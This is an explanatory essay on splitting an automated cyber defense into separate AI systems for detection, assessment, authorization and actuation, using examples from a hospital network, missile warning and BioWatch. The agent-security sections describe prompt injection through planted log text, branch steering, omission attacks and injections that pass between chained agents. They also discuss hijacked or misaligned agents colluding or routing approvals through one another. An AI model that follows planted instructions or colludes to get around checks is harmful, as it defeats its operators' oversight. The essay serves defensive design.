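# Splitting threat detection, assessment, authorization and action across separate AI systems

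## The four functions of a defense and the case for separating them

An automated defense protects something, such as a computer network or a stretch of airspace, by responding to threats without waiting for a person to do the work. It has to notice a possible threat, judge what the threat is, decide whether a response is allowed, and carry the response out. Engineers can build all four functions into one program, or they can give each to a separate AI system so that no system both perceives a threat and acts on it. Banks, armies and constitutional governments divided power in similar ways long before computers existed. In 2026 several research papers applied the principle to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and software executes them.

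### Four functions, four questions

Suppose that AI services guard a hospital's network and receive records of 1,000,000 events a day, such as log-ins, file openings and connections between machines. Ten of those events are real attacks. The rest are the ordinary activity of staff and software, so harmless events outnumber attacks by 99,999 to 1. The services' one strong response is to isolate a machine by cutting it off from the rest of the network. Isolation stops malicious software from spreading, but it also stops a scanner from sending its images to the ward.

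Detection's only job is to read the raw data and raise an alert when something in it may be a threat. For example, it should raise an alert if a workstation in the radiology department opens connections to two hundred other machines at three in the morning.

Assessment judges whether an alert is real, what caused it and how dangerous it is. Two hundred connections at night could come from ransomware (malicious software that encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment) searching for more machines to infect, or from an equipment inventory that the IT department scheduled but forgot to announce.

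Authorization determines whether and how the defense may respond to an assessed threat. This depends more on rules and stakes than on evidence. The same infection might justify isolating a billing computer at once, while a machine that feeds monitors in intensive care has to stay connected until someone arranges a substitute.

Actuation carries out the permitted response and confirms that it is done. For example, after closing a network port, it checks that the port is closed, because the rest of the defense will go wrong if it treats a connected machine as isolated.

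Each function passes its result to the next at a handoff. A defense can err by treating a harmless event as a threat (a false alarm) or a real threat as harmless (a miss). When a single program performs all four functions, a misreading of the data can carry straight through to the response. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a general worry about agents, that people can correct a chatbot's wrong answer before anyone acts on it, but an agent that produces a wrong action has already acted.

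### A chain and two keys

The split draws on two older practices that writers on AI safety often conflate. The two-person rule requires two authorized parties to take part in a sensitive act. The US Air Force applies it to nuclear weapons, where a missile launch needs two officers to turn their keys together. Separation of duties divides a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. Accountants have long used it by having one employee order goods, another confirm that they arrived, and a third pay the invoice. If the company also requires two executives to sign every large cheque, it is applying the two-person rule as well.

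In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for protecting stored information. One was "separation of privilege", which they credited to an observation by R. Needham in 1973. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because its owner can give the keys to different programs, people or organizations. After that, they wrote, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it. Their examples, the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only when two people give the correct command, both require two keys for a single decision.

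*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists separation of duties and dual authorization as distinct practices. Separation of duties, control AC-5, requires an organization to divide functions among different people or roles so that, for instance, the staff who administer access to a system do not also administer its audit records. Dual authorization, listed under control AC-3, requires two authorized individuals to approve a given command. NIST warns organizations to consider the risk of requiring dual authorization where safety depends on an immediate response.

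The difference affects which errors each arrangement can catch. Suppose Assessment mistakes the hospital's equipment inventory for ransomware, and two authorizers must approve isolating the machine. Both read the same assessment, find that the rules permit isolating a machine with ransomware on it, and approve. The second approval does not help, because the error happened before authorization. A pure chain has the opposite weakness, because each function is performed once, by a single system, and no other system checks the result. Authorization decides whether a response to the assessed threat is permitted, and it cannot notice that the threat does not exist unless its designers also give it some evidence of its own.

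A chain limits what each system can do, while a two-key rule has two parties judge the same question. A designer can combine them by applying the two-key rule to the step in the chain where mistakes do the most harm. In both arrangements, every additional party that must agree can also block the response to a real attack.

A chain also works only if nothing can bypass it. Saltzer and Schroeder called this principle "complete mediation": the system must check every access to every object for authority. NIST similarly prefers to arrange programs that filter content between networks in a line, because parallel filters create ways to bypass a check or never run it. If the account under which Detection runs can reach the hospital's network switches, Detection can bypass the other three systems.

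### From separated powers to separate services

The case for dividing functions to guard against abuse comes from political theory. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu argued that there is no liberty where one body makes the laws, executes them and judges disputes under them. Federalist No. 51 (1788), an essay supporting the proposed US Constitution, added that a written division of powers is not enough, and that the people in each branch need both the means and the motive to resist the others. An AI component has no office to defend, so the designer of a split defense has to build in each component's resistance to the others.

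*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) applies checks and balances to an organization's software. Because a language model can invent facts or drift from its objective, the architecture divides the steps leading to an action among separate layers. One layer of agents diagnoses and plans, another decides whether the action is allowed, and another issues a token that the action requires. The issuing layer may refuse a token, but refusing does not give it the right to act, and it cannot change the rules.

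The most ambitious version of this idea predates current AI agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) proposed that developers could match the abilities of a single, very capable agent with a large collection of AI services, each of which performs a task. He was disputing the common assumption that very capable AI must arrive as one agent pursuing broad goals of its own. In a 2018 talk with the same title, he described a service as something that does roughly what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". His favorite example was machine translation, where a system could draw on superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology and still only turn one text into another.

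Drexler's safety argument is that developers can test each service by itself, control what information it receives and keeps, and have independent services check each other's work. He also insisted that the division into services should come from composing components, and that starting with a unitary system and asking how to partition it leads to confusion. For the hospital, this means building four services with four jobs instead of building one general security agent and dividing it afterwards. His later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, divides the work of a large project in much the same way. Competing AI models propose plans, humans with AI advisers choose among them, specialized agents execute the steps, and other systems oversee the work. He argued that a variety of systems with restricted communication would find it hard to collude.

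Drexler conceded that coupled services might develop unintended, agent-like behavior, and he left the conditions for avoiding it to further study. This concern applies to a split defense, because four services wired so that each one's output triggers the next are a coupled system that, as a whole, detects threats and acts on them. Splitting the functions changes how power is distributed inside the defense, but whether the defense as a whole behaves any better than a single agent is an empirical question.

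Recent designs for AI agents mostly separate fewer functions than a defense needs. *Faramesh* (2026) separates proposal, which is reversible and untrusted, from authorization, which follows fixed rules and has no side effects, and from execution, which changes the world and may be irreversible. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* has a planner that drafts actions, a policy gate that approves or rejects them, an executor that performs only approved actions, and an auditor that reviews the record on a schedule. These divisions match Authorization and Actuation well, but they leave noticing and judging threats together on the proposing side. That is a gap in a defense, because an attacker may have written some of the data that the proposer reads.

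### What counts as separate

To be separate, two systems need different models, input data, credentials, operators and machines. Without these differences, they can still be one system in practice, even if they have different names and a line between them on a diagram.

The model comes first because it is the easiest thing to share. If Detection and Assessment run on the same model, a disguise that fools one will probably fool the other, and both will have any flaw that came from training. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate systems fail together. Giving two copies of a model different instructions does not remove this risk. NIST's definition of independence for content filters sets a strict standard. It requires two filters to use different code and different supporting libraries, such as image libraries from two vendors, and to run as separate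 processes.

Giving the systems different input data matters just as much, and a design that doesn't do this can fail even with two excellent models. An Assessment system that reads only the alert is judging Detection's description of the event, not the event itself. The AAM/5C model has the same weakness, because if an agent falsifies the context it sends to the deciding layer, the resulting verdict follows the rules exactly but is wrong.

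Credentials are the passwords, keys and certificates that a computer accepts as proof of permission. If Assessment logs in under an account that can also isolate machines, then anyone who takes over Assessment can isolate machines, even if its instructions leave that to Actuation. Saltzer and Schroeder also had a principle for this, least privilege, under which every program should run with only the permissions its job requires.

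The operator is whoever runs a system and can change it. When one administrator or vendor controls all four services, they can quickly rewrite them all, and a single faulty update can break them all. NIST's rule that different people should administer access and audit functions addresses deliberate misuse of that control.

An intruder can use a shared machine to move from one system to the next. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that every mechanism common to several users is a potential information path between them. *Parallax* (2026) goes furthest in separating systems. The part of the agent that reasons and the part that executes share no process, memory or capabilities, and communicate only through a defined interface. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (2026) is less strict because physical separation adds interfaces, delay and new ways to fail,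 and its worked example already needs 27 exchanges to answer one question. It recommends separate machines for functions that need distinct credentials or levels of trust, or that scale or change at different rates. Other functions can share a machine if their ownership and enforcement points stay distinct.

For a hospital with a limited budget, the relaxed position seems sensible for every pair of services except Detection and Actuation. Detection reads whatever an attacker sends, and Actuation can cut machines off, so if only two of the four services can have their own machines, it should be those two. Sharing any one of the five things weakens the split without eliminating it, and a designer who has to share something should at least know which kind of failure that allows.

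### Three claims to test

Advocates of the split claim three gains, and each holds only under conditions.

One argument for separation is that a single error does not lead to action. If Detection mistakes the inventory scan for an attack, Assessment may find that the scan is harmless, and the workstation stays connected. This works when a later system has both the evidence to notice the mistake and the authority to stop the process. If later systems merely accept what they receive, the error still leads to action, but after a delay.

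Another claim is that separation stops a system from acting alone if an attacker hijacks it or if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Parallax* makes the strongest form of this claim, that a fully compromised agent cannot harm its host because it can only propose actions and every proposal must pass independent validation. The precedent is OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, which keeps the code that handles outside input separate from the code that holds the privileges.

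The strong form of the case for separation claims too much. A validator can approve a harmful proposal that looks reasonable, and an attacker who controls Detection could feed the hospital false alerts until the defense isolated its own healthy machines. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* treats resistance to collusion as a hypothesis that depends on intact inputs, and lists the absence of any bypass as still to be measured. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* cites an industry analysis according to which the separation breaks down when agents can route approvals through one another. Validation also can't stop a hijacked Detection system from staying silent during an attack, which does harm and needs no approval. The split therefore protects much better against wrongful actions than against failures to act.

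The remaining claim is that each system holds less power. Saltzer and Schroeder favored this because it limits the damage from an accident or error and shortens the list of programs to examine when someone has misused a privilege. This claim is the easiest of the three to check, because an auditor can list what each account can do. For Detection, Assessment and Authorization, that list should include no direct access to hospital machines. But Actuation keeps the full power to isolate machines and loses only the choice of when to use it, so anyone who steals its credentials can cut off the intensive care unit without involving the other three systems.

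## Detection: the system that reads hostile data and cannot act

The detection system reads whatever attackers send to the network, so in a split defense it can raise alerts but cannot control the machines it watches.

### From raw data to an alert

In the hospital, servers, switches and workstations write a record whenever someone logs in, opens a file or makes a connection. Software collects the records, puts them into a common format and groups related ones, such as all the connections one workstation made in the past five minutes. The detector gives each group a score, which is higher the more suspicious the activity looks. If the score reaches a threshold that the engineers chose beforehand, the detector raises an alert. Otherwise the records go into storage, and in a simple chain no later system looks at them.

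The score can come from a hand-written rule, a statistical model of a workstation's normal behavior, or a neural network trained on past attacks. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) describes a detector of the last kind, which protects AI agents from malicious text. A pretrained model scores the text for riskiness, and the software rejects it if the score reaches the threshold. This system detects and acts in one step, so each false alarm blocks harmless text. In a split defense, the same score would only produce an alert.

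Every threshold produces errors, because attacks and harmless activity can look alike. Ransomware and the forgotten equipment inventory both open two hundred connections at night. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Only better data or a better scoring method can reduce both.

Suppose a strict threshold catches six of the hospital's ten daily attacks and raises ten false alarms, while a loose one catches nine and raises 1,000. The loose threshold flags only 0.1% of harmless events, but harmless events outnumber attacks so heavily that just 9 of its 1,009 alerts are real, or less than 1%. With the strict threshold, 6 of 16 alerts are real.

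The better threshold depends on what an alert triggers. Let *p* be the probability that an event is an attack, *M* the loss from missing an attack and *F* the loss from a false alarm. The expected loss is *pM* without an alert and, if an alert on a real attack always stops it, (1 − *p*)*F* with one. Raising the alert therefore has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*).

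If a missed attack costs the hospital 10,000 units and isolating a healthy machine costs 1,000, a detector that isolates machines by itself should respond only when the probability of an attack is above about 9%. If a false alarm only makes Assessment check something harmless, at a cost of 1 unit, the detector should raise an alert at any probability above 0.01%. In the example, moving from the strict threshold to the loose one catches three more attacks, which saves 30,000 units, but adds 990 false alarms. Those cost 990,000 units if each one isolates a machine, and 990 if each one prompts a check.

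Another reason to make Detection sensitive is that Assessment can throw out a false alarm but never receives the events that Detection passed over. If Assessment recognizes 90% of the real attacks it receives, the hospital catches about eight attacks a day with the loose threshold and about five with the strict one.

The number of alerts Assessment can check while a response would still help, though, limits how sensitive Detection can usefully be. If Assessment can check 500 a day, the loose threshold leaves half of the alerts unread, and some of those may be real. An attacker who knows this can also set off hundreds of harmless alerts to hide a real one.

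### The attacker writes part of the input

Giving power to a program that reads hostile data was dangerous long before language models existed. Microsoft ran its Windows Defender Antivirus with high privileges so that it could inspect the whole system. Security researchers inside and outside the company found flaws in its file-reading code that might have let a malicious file run an attacker's program. Microsoft had not seen anyone use these flaws in a real attack, but since October 26, 2018, it has let users run the antivirus in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a hijacked program can reach. Microsoft describes this as a first for a full antivirus product. A privileged detector can also do damage with no attacker present, as in 2024, when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world.

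Programmers can repair a flaw in a file reader once they find it, but a detector built on a language model is vulnerable to prompt injection, which they may never be able to fix. In this attack, someone hides instructions in data that the model will process, and the model follows them as if they came from its operator. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the problem is so hard to fix. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone enters text in a web form and the database runs it as a command. Developers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately. A language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between them.

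David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but he argues that language models are inherently confusable, so designers should limit the harm a fooled model can do. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model processing a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. Anyone on the internet who tries to log in to the hospital's website chooses the user name that appears in the log, and so writes part of what Detection reads. The hospital would not let that stranger isolate a machine, so it should not let Detection do so either.

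Security logs are an especially easy target because security systems routinely record what attackers do. An attacker who wants to reach someone's email assistant, by contrast, has to get a message in front of it. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) measured how often text planted in logs misled a model that analyzed them. The average success rate was 26.6% with a plain prompt and 11.8% with the strongest of four simple defenses. The study tested one small, older model on synthetic logs, so these rates are weak evidence of how a current model would handle real ones. But the model had no tools and planted text still misled it, so taking away a detector's power to act does not stop an attacker from changing its output.

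### Keeping the reader away from the tools

Developers can respond to prompt injection in two broad ways. They can try to make the model resist it, by training the model or filtering its input, or they can arrange the system so that a fooled model cannot do much. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, favor the second, because training and filters make attacks harder but cannot guarantee that they fail. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that follow this principle, all of which make the agent less flexible.

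*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed the best-known design, the dual-model pattern, for personal assistants. A privileged model receives the user's instructions, plans the work and can use tools, but it never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. If the user wants to email someone whose address is in a document, the quarantined model finds the address and the system stores it under a label. The privileged model can then request an email to that label without seeing the address. Software with no language model in it replaces the label with the real address when it sends the email.

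CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) turns this pattern into a program. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model reads only the user's request and a description of the available tools, then writes a Python program that sets out every step. The program calls the quarantined model to get information from untrusted data. As the program runs, separate software tracks where each value came from and checks it against security policies before any tool uses it. A policy might forbid sending private data to someone who has no right to read it. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a new one.

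This protection makes agents much less useful. *Twin Agent* (2026) compared agents with and without CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents office, travel and banking tasks and plants malicious instructions in the data they read. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an unprotected agent completed 61.9% of the tasks, and 41.5% of the attacks on it succeeded. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 30.9% of the tasks. The researchers gave CaMeL a smaller budget than its designers had, which they say lowered its score from about 35%. Even at 35%, CaMeL would have reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. This loss may shrink as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that an extension of CaMeL lost less usefulness with more capable models, and that the loss was modest for the strongest.

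The loss also depends on how much of the work can be planned in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planner could not see the screen, so it had to prepare for everything that might appear there. Its plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 in AgentDojo, and the protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

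A hospital defense should be easier to plan, because it has only a few responses to choose from. But these assistants start work when a trusted user asks for something, while a defense starts when something suspicious appears in data that an attacker may have written. A privileged model has no trusted request to turn into a program, so the hospital's staff have to write the steps beforehand and let alerts supply only the details.

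Another of the six designs suits Detection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that searches files for invoices by giving each file to an isolated model, which returns only yes or no. A malicious file can then do no more than get itself counted as an invoice. If the hospital scored each group of records in a separate model call, an attacker's text could distort only the verdict on its own group. But an attack spread over many machines would not show up in any single call, so ordinary software would first have to count and group the connections.

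Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quicker test of a design, based on three properties: an agent can process untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate with the outside. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of the three in any one session. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve the agent's actions. Meta's example is an email assistant that reads a spam message containing hidden instructions, collects the user's private mail and sends it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three properties would stop this attack.

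A single security agent doing the whole job at the hospital would have all three properties. When the job is split, Detection reads hostile data and sensitive records but changes nothing, and Actuation changes things but should never read the logs. However, the rule applies to one agent in one session, so a split system can easily satisfy it without being safe. If Detection copies an attacker's text into an alert, the next system that reads the alert is also processing untrustworthy input, even if its designers didn't intend it to. Meta warns that designs that satisfy the rule can still fail, for instance when a user approves a warning without reading it.

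### What a detector can do without acting

In all these designs, the system that reads the data still controls what information the others receive. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an assistant sends the day's schedule to the user's boss. Text planted in the calendar cannot make the assistant write to anyone else, but it can change what the message says. This is a serious weakness in a defense, because the content of Detection's message determines what the other three systems do.

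Foerster and colleagues call one form of this branch steering. In their setup, the attacker could not add steps to the plan but could fool the model that looked at the screen into giving a false answer, which sent the agent down a branch the attacker preferred. The planner had allowed every step on that branch. They also tried two safeguards, checking the model's answer against the web page's underlying code and asking a second model, and designed attacks to probe the limits of both. They concluded that safeguards of this kind can only lower the probability that an attack on such an agent succeeds. In the hospital, leaving a machine connected is always an approved response, so to keep an infected machine online, an attacker only has to make the infection look like the equipment inventory.

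Omission is harder to notice than a false statement. Planted text succeeded more often when Pandey and Bhujang asked their model to summarize incidents than when they asked it only to label events. In the summaries, the manipulated model rarely stated explicitly that the activity was harmless. It left the attack out, played it down or suggested that no action was needed, and a monitor that searched only for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these cases. This is a good reason to have Detection fill in fixed fields instead of writing a free account of what happened, although the model can still put the wrong value in them.

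Randomly checking the events that Detection passed over would not help much either. If it missed one attack among a million events, a sample of 1,000 would include that attack only one time in a thousand. The hospital could instead plant harmless imitations of attacks in the data and check whether Detection flags them. This would reveal whether the detector had stopped working, but it would not expose an attacker whose disguise worked only for their own traffic.

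Detection's output can also carry an attack into the next system. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants from a database. They hid an instruction in the database. The querying and coordinating agents both kept to their plans, but the coordinator placed the summary inside its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its trusted user. The messaging agent sent the summary to the colleague and then emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection and 0.2% of the time when each agent had its own. The low average is reassuring about typical attacks, but the experiment shows that each agent's guarantee did not extend to the group. Their remedy sends trusted instructions and untrusted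 data between agents through separate channels, and no attack succeeded against it.

A designer could protect the next system by limiting what it sees. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google's Chrome browser does this with an AI agent that carries out tasks on websites. One model reads web pages and proposes actions, and a separate critic approves or rejects each one. The critic sees only a description of the proposed action, not unfiltered web content, so a malicious page cannot reach it directly.

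This works in Chrome partly because the critic can compare an action with a trusted reference, the user's stated goal. Assessment has no equivalent, because it must find out whether an attack is happening. If it sees only Detection's description, it is hard to manipulate through hidden text but easy to mislead with a false description. If it also reads the raw logs, it can catch Detection's mistakes but is exposed to the same planted text. One way to avoid this trade-off is to use independent sensors, whose evidence never passes through Detection.

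### What an alert should carry

Because later systems depend on the alert, its format matters almost as much as the detector's accuracy. If an alert contains only "ransomware, radiology workstation", Assessment has to accept or reject that conclusion without anything to check it against. A better alert includes the evidence, the source of each piece of evidence and the detector's uncertainty.

For the radiology workstation, the evidence would be the number of connections, their times and the machines contacted, with references to the original records. The detector must not be able to change those records, because a hijacked detector could alter them to match its alert. Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026) propose a similar design for Brazil's armed forces in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*. Each threat estimate reaches an officer with a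 chain of evidence that the officer can trace to radar detections, intercepted signals or intelligence reports. They have not built the system, but they suggest measuring how many of its recommendations arrive with a complete chain. A hospital could measure its alerts in the same way.

An alert should record the source of each field as well as the name of the sensor. It should mark which fields an outsider could have written, such as an attempted user name, and which came from the hospital's own equipment, such as a switch's count of connections. Assessment can then give more weight to the count and treat the user name only as data. Pandey and Bhujang recommend keeping this information attached to each field and requiring a model to cite the specific fields that support any judgment that an event is harmless. In a split defense, the citation requirement would apply to Assessment as well,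 because wrongly closing an alert lets a real attack through.

Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* advises developers to add signals of uncertainty to systems that support high-impact decisions, so that people do not rely on the systems too much. A detector's raw score is a poor signal because people can mistake a score of 95 out of 100 for a 95% chance of an attack, when fewer than 1% of all alerts are real at the loose threshold. The hospital can get a more useful number by checking its records for how often past alerts with similar scores turned out to be attacks. That number accounts only for ordinary errors. An attacker who has learned to fool the detector can make a real attack score like a harmless event, and past alerts would then give a low probability with no sign of a problem.

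## Assessment: a second look at different evidence

Most of the information Assessment needs about the radiology workstation is outside the alert. It can query the workstation to find which program opened the two hundred connections, search the IT department's calendar for a job that night, and check whether files on the hospital's servers are becoming unreadable. If Detection misread a log, Assessment may still reach the right answer from these sources.

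### Why most alerts about rare threats are false

Suppose that Detection catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless events. On a day with ten attacks and 999,990 harmless events, it raises about 10 true alerts and 10,000 false ones, so roughly one alert in a thousand is real. The 99% is the chance that an attack causes an alert, but the chance that an alert comes from an attack also depends on how common attacks are. If half of all events were attacks, 99% of the same detector's alerts would be real. People often ignore how common attacks are and expect 99% of alerts to be real, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

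In this example, an assessor then forwards 95% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones. A third check forwards 95% of the true alerts that reach it and 5% of the false ones.

| After | Real attacks passed on | False alarms passed on | Share that is real | Attacks missed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| Assessment | 9.4 | 100 | 9% | 0.6 |
| Third check | 8.9 | 5 | 64% | 1.1 |

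Before any check, the odds that an event is an attack are 1 to 99,999. Each check that passes the event on multiplies those odds by a ratio, the share of attacks it passes on divided by the share of harmless events it passes on. The ratio is 99 for the detector, 95 for the assessor and 19 for the third check, so the odds are about 1.8 to 1 for an event that passes all three. Because the assessor already passes on 95% of attacks, catching more of them would barely raise its ratio. Halving the share of harmless events it passes on, from 1% to 0.5%, would double it.

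Every check also throws away some real attacks, so adding one does not always pay. Suppose a check receives *T* real attacks and *N* false alarms, and passes on a share *t* of the attacks and a share *f* of the false alarms. It adds *T*(1 − *t*) misses and prevents *N*(1 − *f*) false actions. If *M* is again the loss from a miss and *F* the loss from acting on a false alarm, the check lowers the expected loss when

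*M*/*F* < *N*(1 − *f*) / [*T*(1 − *t*)].

The assessor prevents 9,900 false actions a day but misses about one real attack every two days, so it is worth adding if a missed attack does less harm than about 20,000 false actions. The third check prevents only 95 more false actions a day and misses nearly as many attacks as the assessor, so it is worth adding only if a missed attack does less harm than about 200 false actions.

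In the earlier hospital example, the loss is 10,000 units for a miss and 1,000 for isolating a healthy machine, so the ratio is 10 and both checks reduce the expected loss. It falls from about 10 million units a day with Detection alone to about 106,000 with the assessor and 16,000 with the third check added. But if a missed attack could close the hospital for weeks and do 1,000 times as much damage as a false isolation, adding the third check would raise the expected loss by about half. The ratio can also differ between machines in the same building, so a third check may be worthwhile for a monitor in intensive care but not for a billing computer.

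All these figures assume independent errors, meaning that Assessment is no more likely to misjudge an event because Detection misjudged it. If both systems rely mainly on the number of connections, both will misjudge the forgotten equipment inventory, and far more than 100 false alarms will get through.

### Satellites, radar and three levels of conference

The US missile warning system had the same problem with much higher stakes, and Congress published a count of its false alarms. After a series of false alerts, Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported to the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*. Infrared satellites gave the first sign of a launch. They detected the heat of a burning rocket motor and compared it with the heat of earlier Soviet missiles. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground produce similar heat, and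 the senators called the balance between missing a launch and flooding the system with irrelevant signals "a continuing problem".

The Air Force kept the satellites sensitive and checked them with ground radar, which tracks objects in flight. A large fire may look like a rocket motor to a satellite, but a radar would find no object to track. The military calls this use of two physical effects dual phenomenology, and Hart and Goldwater described it as a fundamental feature of the system. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985), commanders took no significant action on a satellite warning until another source confirmed it, except when a single source gave early and substantial evidence. Without that exception, an enemy could have blocked any response by disabling the radars. Operators at one type of radar site also reported how confident they were in each detection.

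People then judged the combined evidence in up to three stages. When the data showed a possible threat or were ambiguous, duty officers at four command posts held a missile display conference. They included officers of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly, and of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US nuclear bombers. This conference ended when NORAD's commander judged whether the data showed a threat to North America. If a threat was possible, more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joined a threat assessment conference. They tried to work out the nature of the threat and could order preliminary steps to help US forces survive an attack. The last stage was a missile attack conference, which included the president.

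Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. Some dealt with harmless signals and others with changes to the sensors. The command posts held another 78 display conferences in 1979, and 69 in the first half of 1980, on detections that might have threatened North America. Over the same eighteen months they held four threat assessment conferences, about one for every 37 possible threats. Nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. The early stages could be sensitive because duty officers handled almost all the false alarms and senior commanders rarely had to join a call.

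The four threat assessment conferences had different causes. In October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, misidentified part of an old rocket about to fall out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the Pentagon woke William Odom, a White House military aide, who wondered how to use the "four or five minutes" that remained. In November someone accidentally fed simulated attack data into NORAD's live computer system. In March 1980 a Soviet training launch briefly seemed to be heading for North America, and in June a faulty computer chip produced false signs of attack.

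Two of these alarms came from inside the computers. In such cases, a second sensor helps only if the people judging the alarm can see its data directly. Part of the warning system allowed this. The satellites and the main radars watching for submarine-launched missiles sent their data straight to all four command posts, which also received NORAD's analysis of it. The hospital could similarly let Assessment read the network switches' own counts, bypassing the software that prepares data for Detection.

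The March 1980 incident shows how quickly better evidence can settle a case. In a memo to the national security adviser the next day, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), Odom wrote that the projected landing area of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The conference began at 9:32 p.m. and ended five minutes later, after officers had established that the missiles' impact was in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. By then the Strategic Air Command had changed its readiness, and the president's emergency command aircraft had begun to roll. Odom thought the duty officers might have avoided the conference, but he considered it prudent to call one.

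These counts are much better evidence about false alarms than about misses, because no enemy attacked in those years. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have recognized a real attack if stray data had arrived just before it. After months of only false alarms, an assessor may come to expect the next alarm to be false too. The arithmetic above does not account for this, because it uses fixed pass rates for the assessor.

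The senators also considered who should run the warning system. Giving it to the Strategic Air Command would have put the same organization in charge of judging an attack and responding to it. They recommended keeping these responsibilities separate because both would have to be carried out at a moment of great tension and involve different considerations. Nobody they asked disagreed, but they found little or no formal study of the question and called the conclusion intuitive. Their recommendation therefore rests on the shared judgment of experienced people, and their report does not compare separate and combined systems.

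### BioWatch, where every positive was false

The United States also monitors the air of its large cities for dangerous microbes. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started this program, BioWatch, in 2003, after letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes the process in *Biosurveillance* (2015). About 600 collectors draw air through filters, and staff carry the filters to public health laboratories. Technicians there look for five dangerous agents using the polymerase chain reaction, which copies chosen stretches of DNA until there is enough to identify. They screen for each agent with one test. If it is positive, they run several more tests for other parts of that agent's DNA, and if those are positive too, they declare a "BioWatch Actionable Result".

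After a positive result, a local committee of public health officials, first responders and others works with DHS to judge whether the result means a risk to the public and to choose a response, such as an evacuation. The committee can use evidence that the laboratory lacks, such as whether local hospitals are seeing unusual illnesses. BioWatch therefore separates detection from assessment, but it gives assessment and authorization to the same people.

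From 2003 through 2014 the laboratories declared 149 positives, and GAO reports that officials linked none of them to an attack or a threat to public health. According to WorldDisk, a weak source that carries a copy of an encyclopedia article, state and local officials had never ordered an evacuation or handed out emergency medicines because of a positive as of mid-2012. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, put the number of samples in the millions, so fewer than one in 10,000 gave a false positive. That is far lower than the 1% rate of the hospital's detector, but every positive was still false because there were no attacks to detect.

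Most of the positives came from a harmless relative of the bacterium that causes tularemia, a disease that can be fatal. The relative lives naturally in the environment, but scientists had never had reason to measure how common it was. The verification tests did not help much because they examined the same sample by the same method, and the relative's DNA could match those tests too. Until late 2011, the laboratories got both the screening and verification tests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). DHS then introduced screening tests from the Department of Defense that looked for different stretches of DNA, and in December 2012 it added tests meant to tell the dangerous species from the harmless one.

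There were no positives in 2013 or 2014. The different tests may have helped, but GAO did not check whether they caused the fall, and the yearly number had already varied between 4 and 31 without explanation. In 2011, DHS had also adopted a stricter standard for calling a test positive. A stricter standard generally makes a test more likely to miss a real agent, so the fall in false alarms may have come with some loss of sensitivity.

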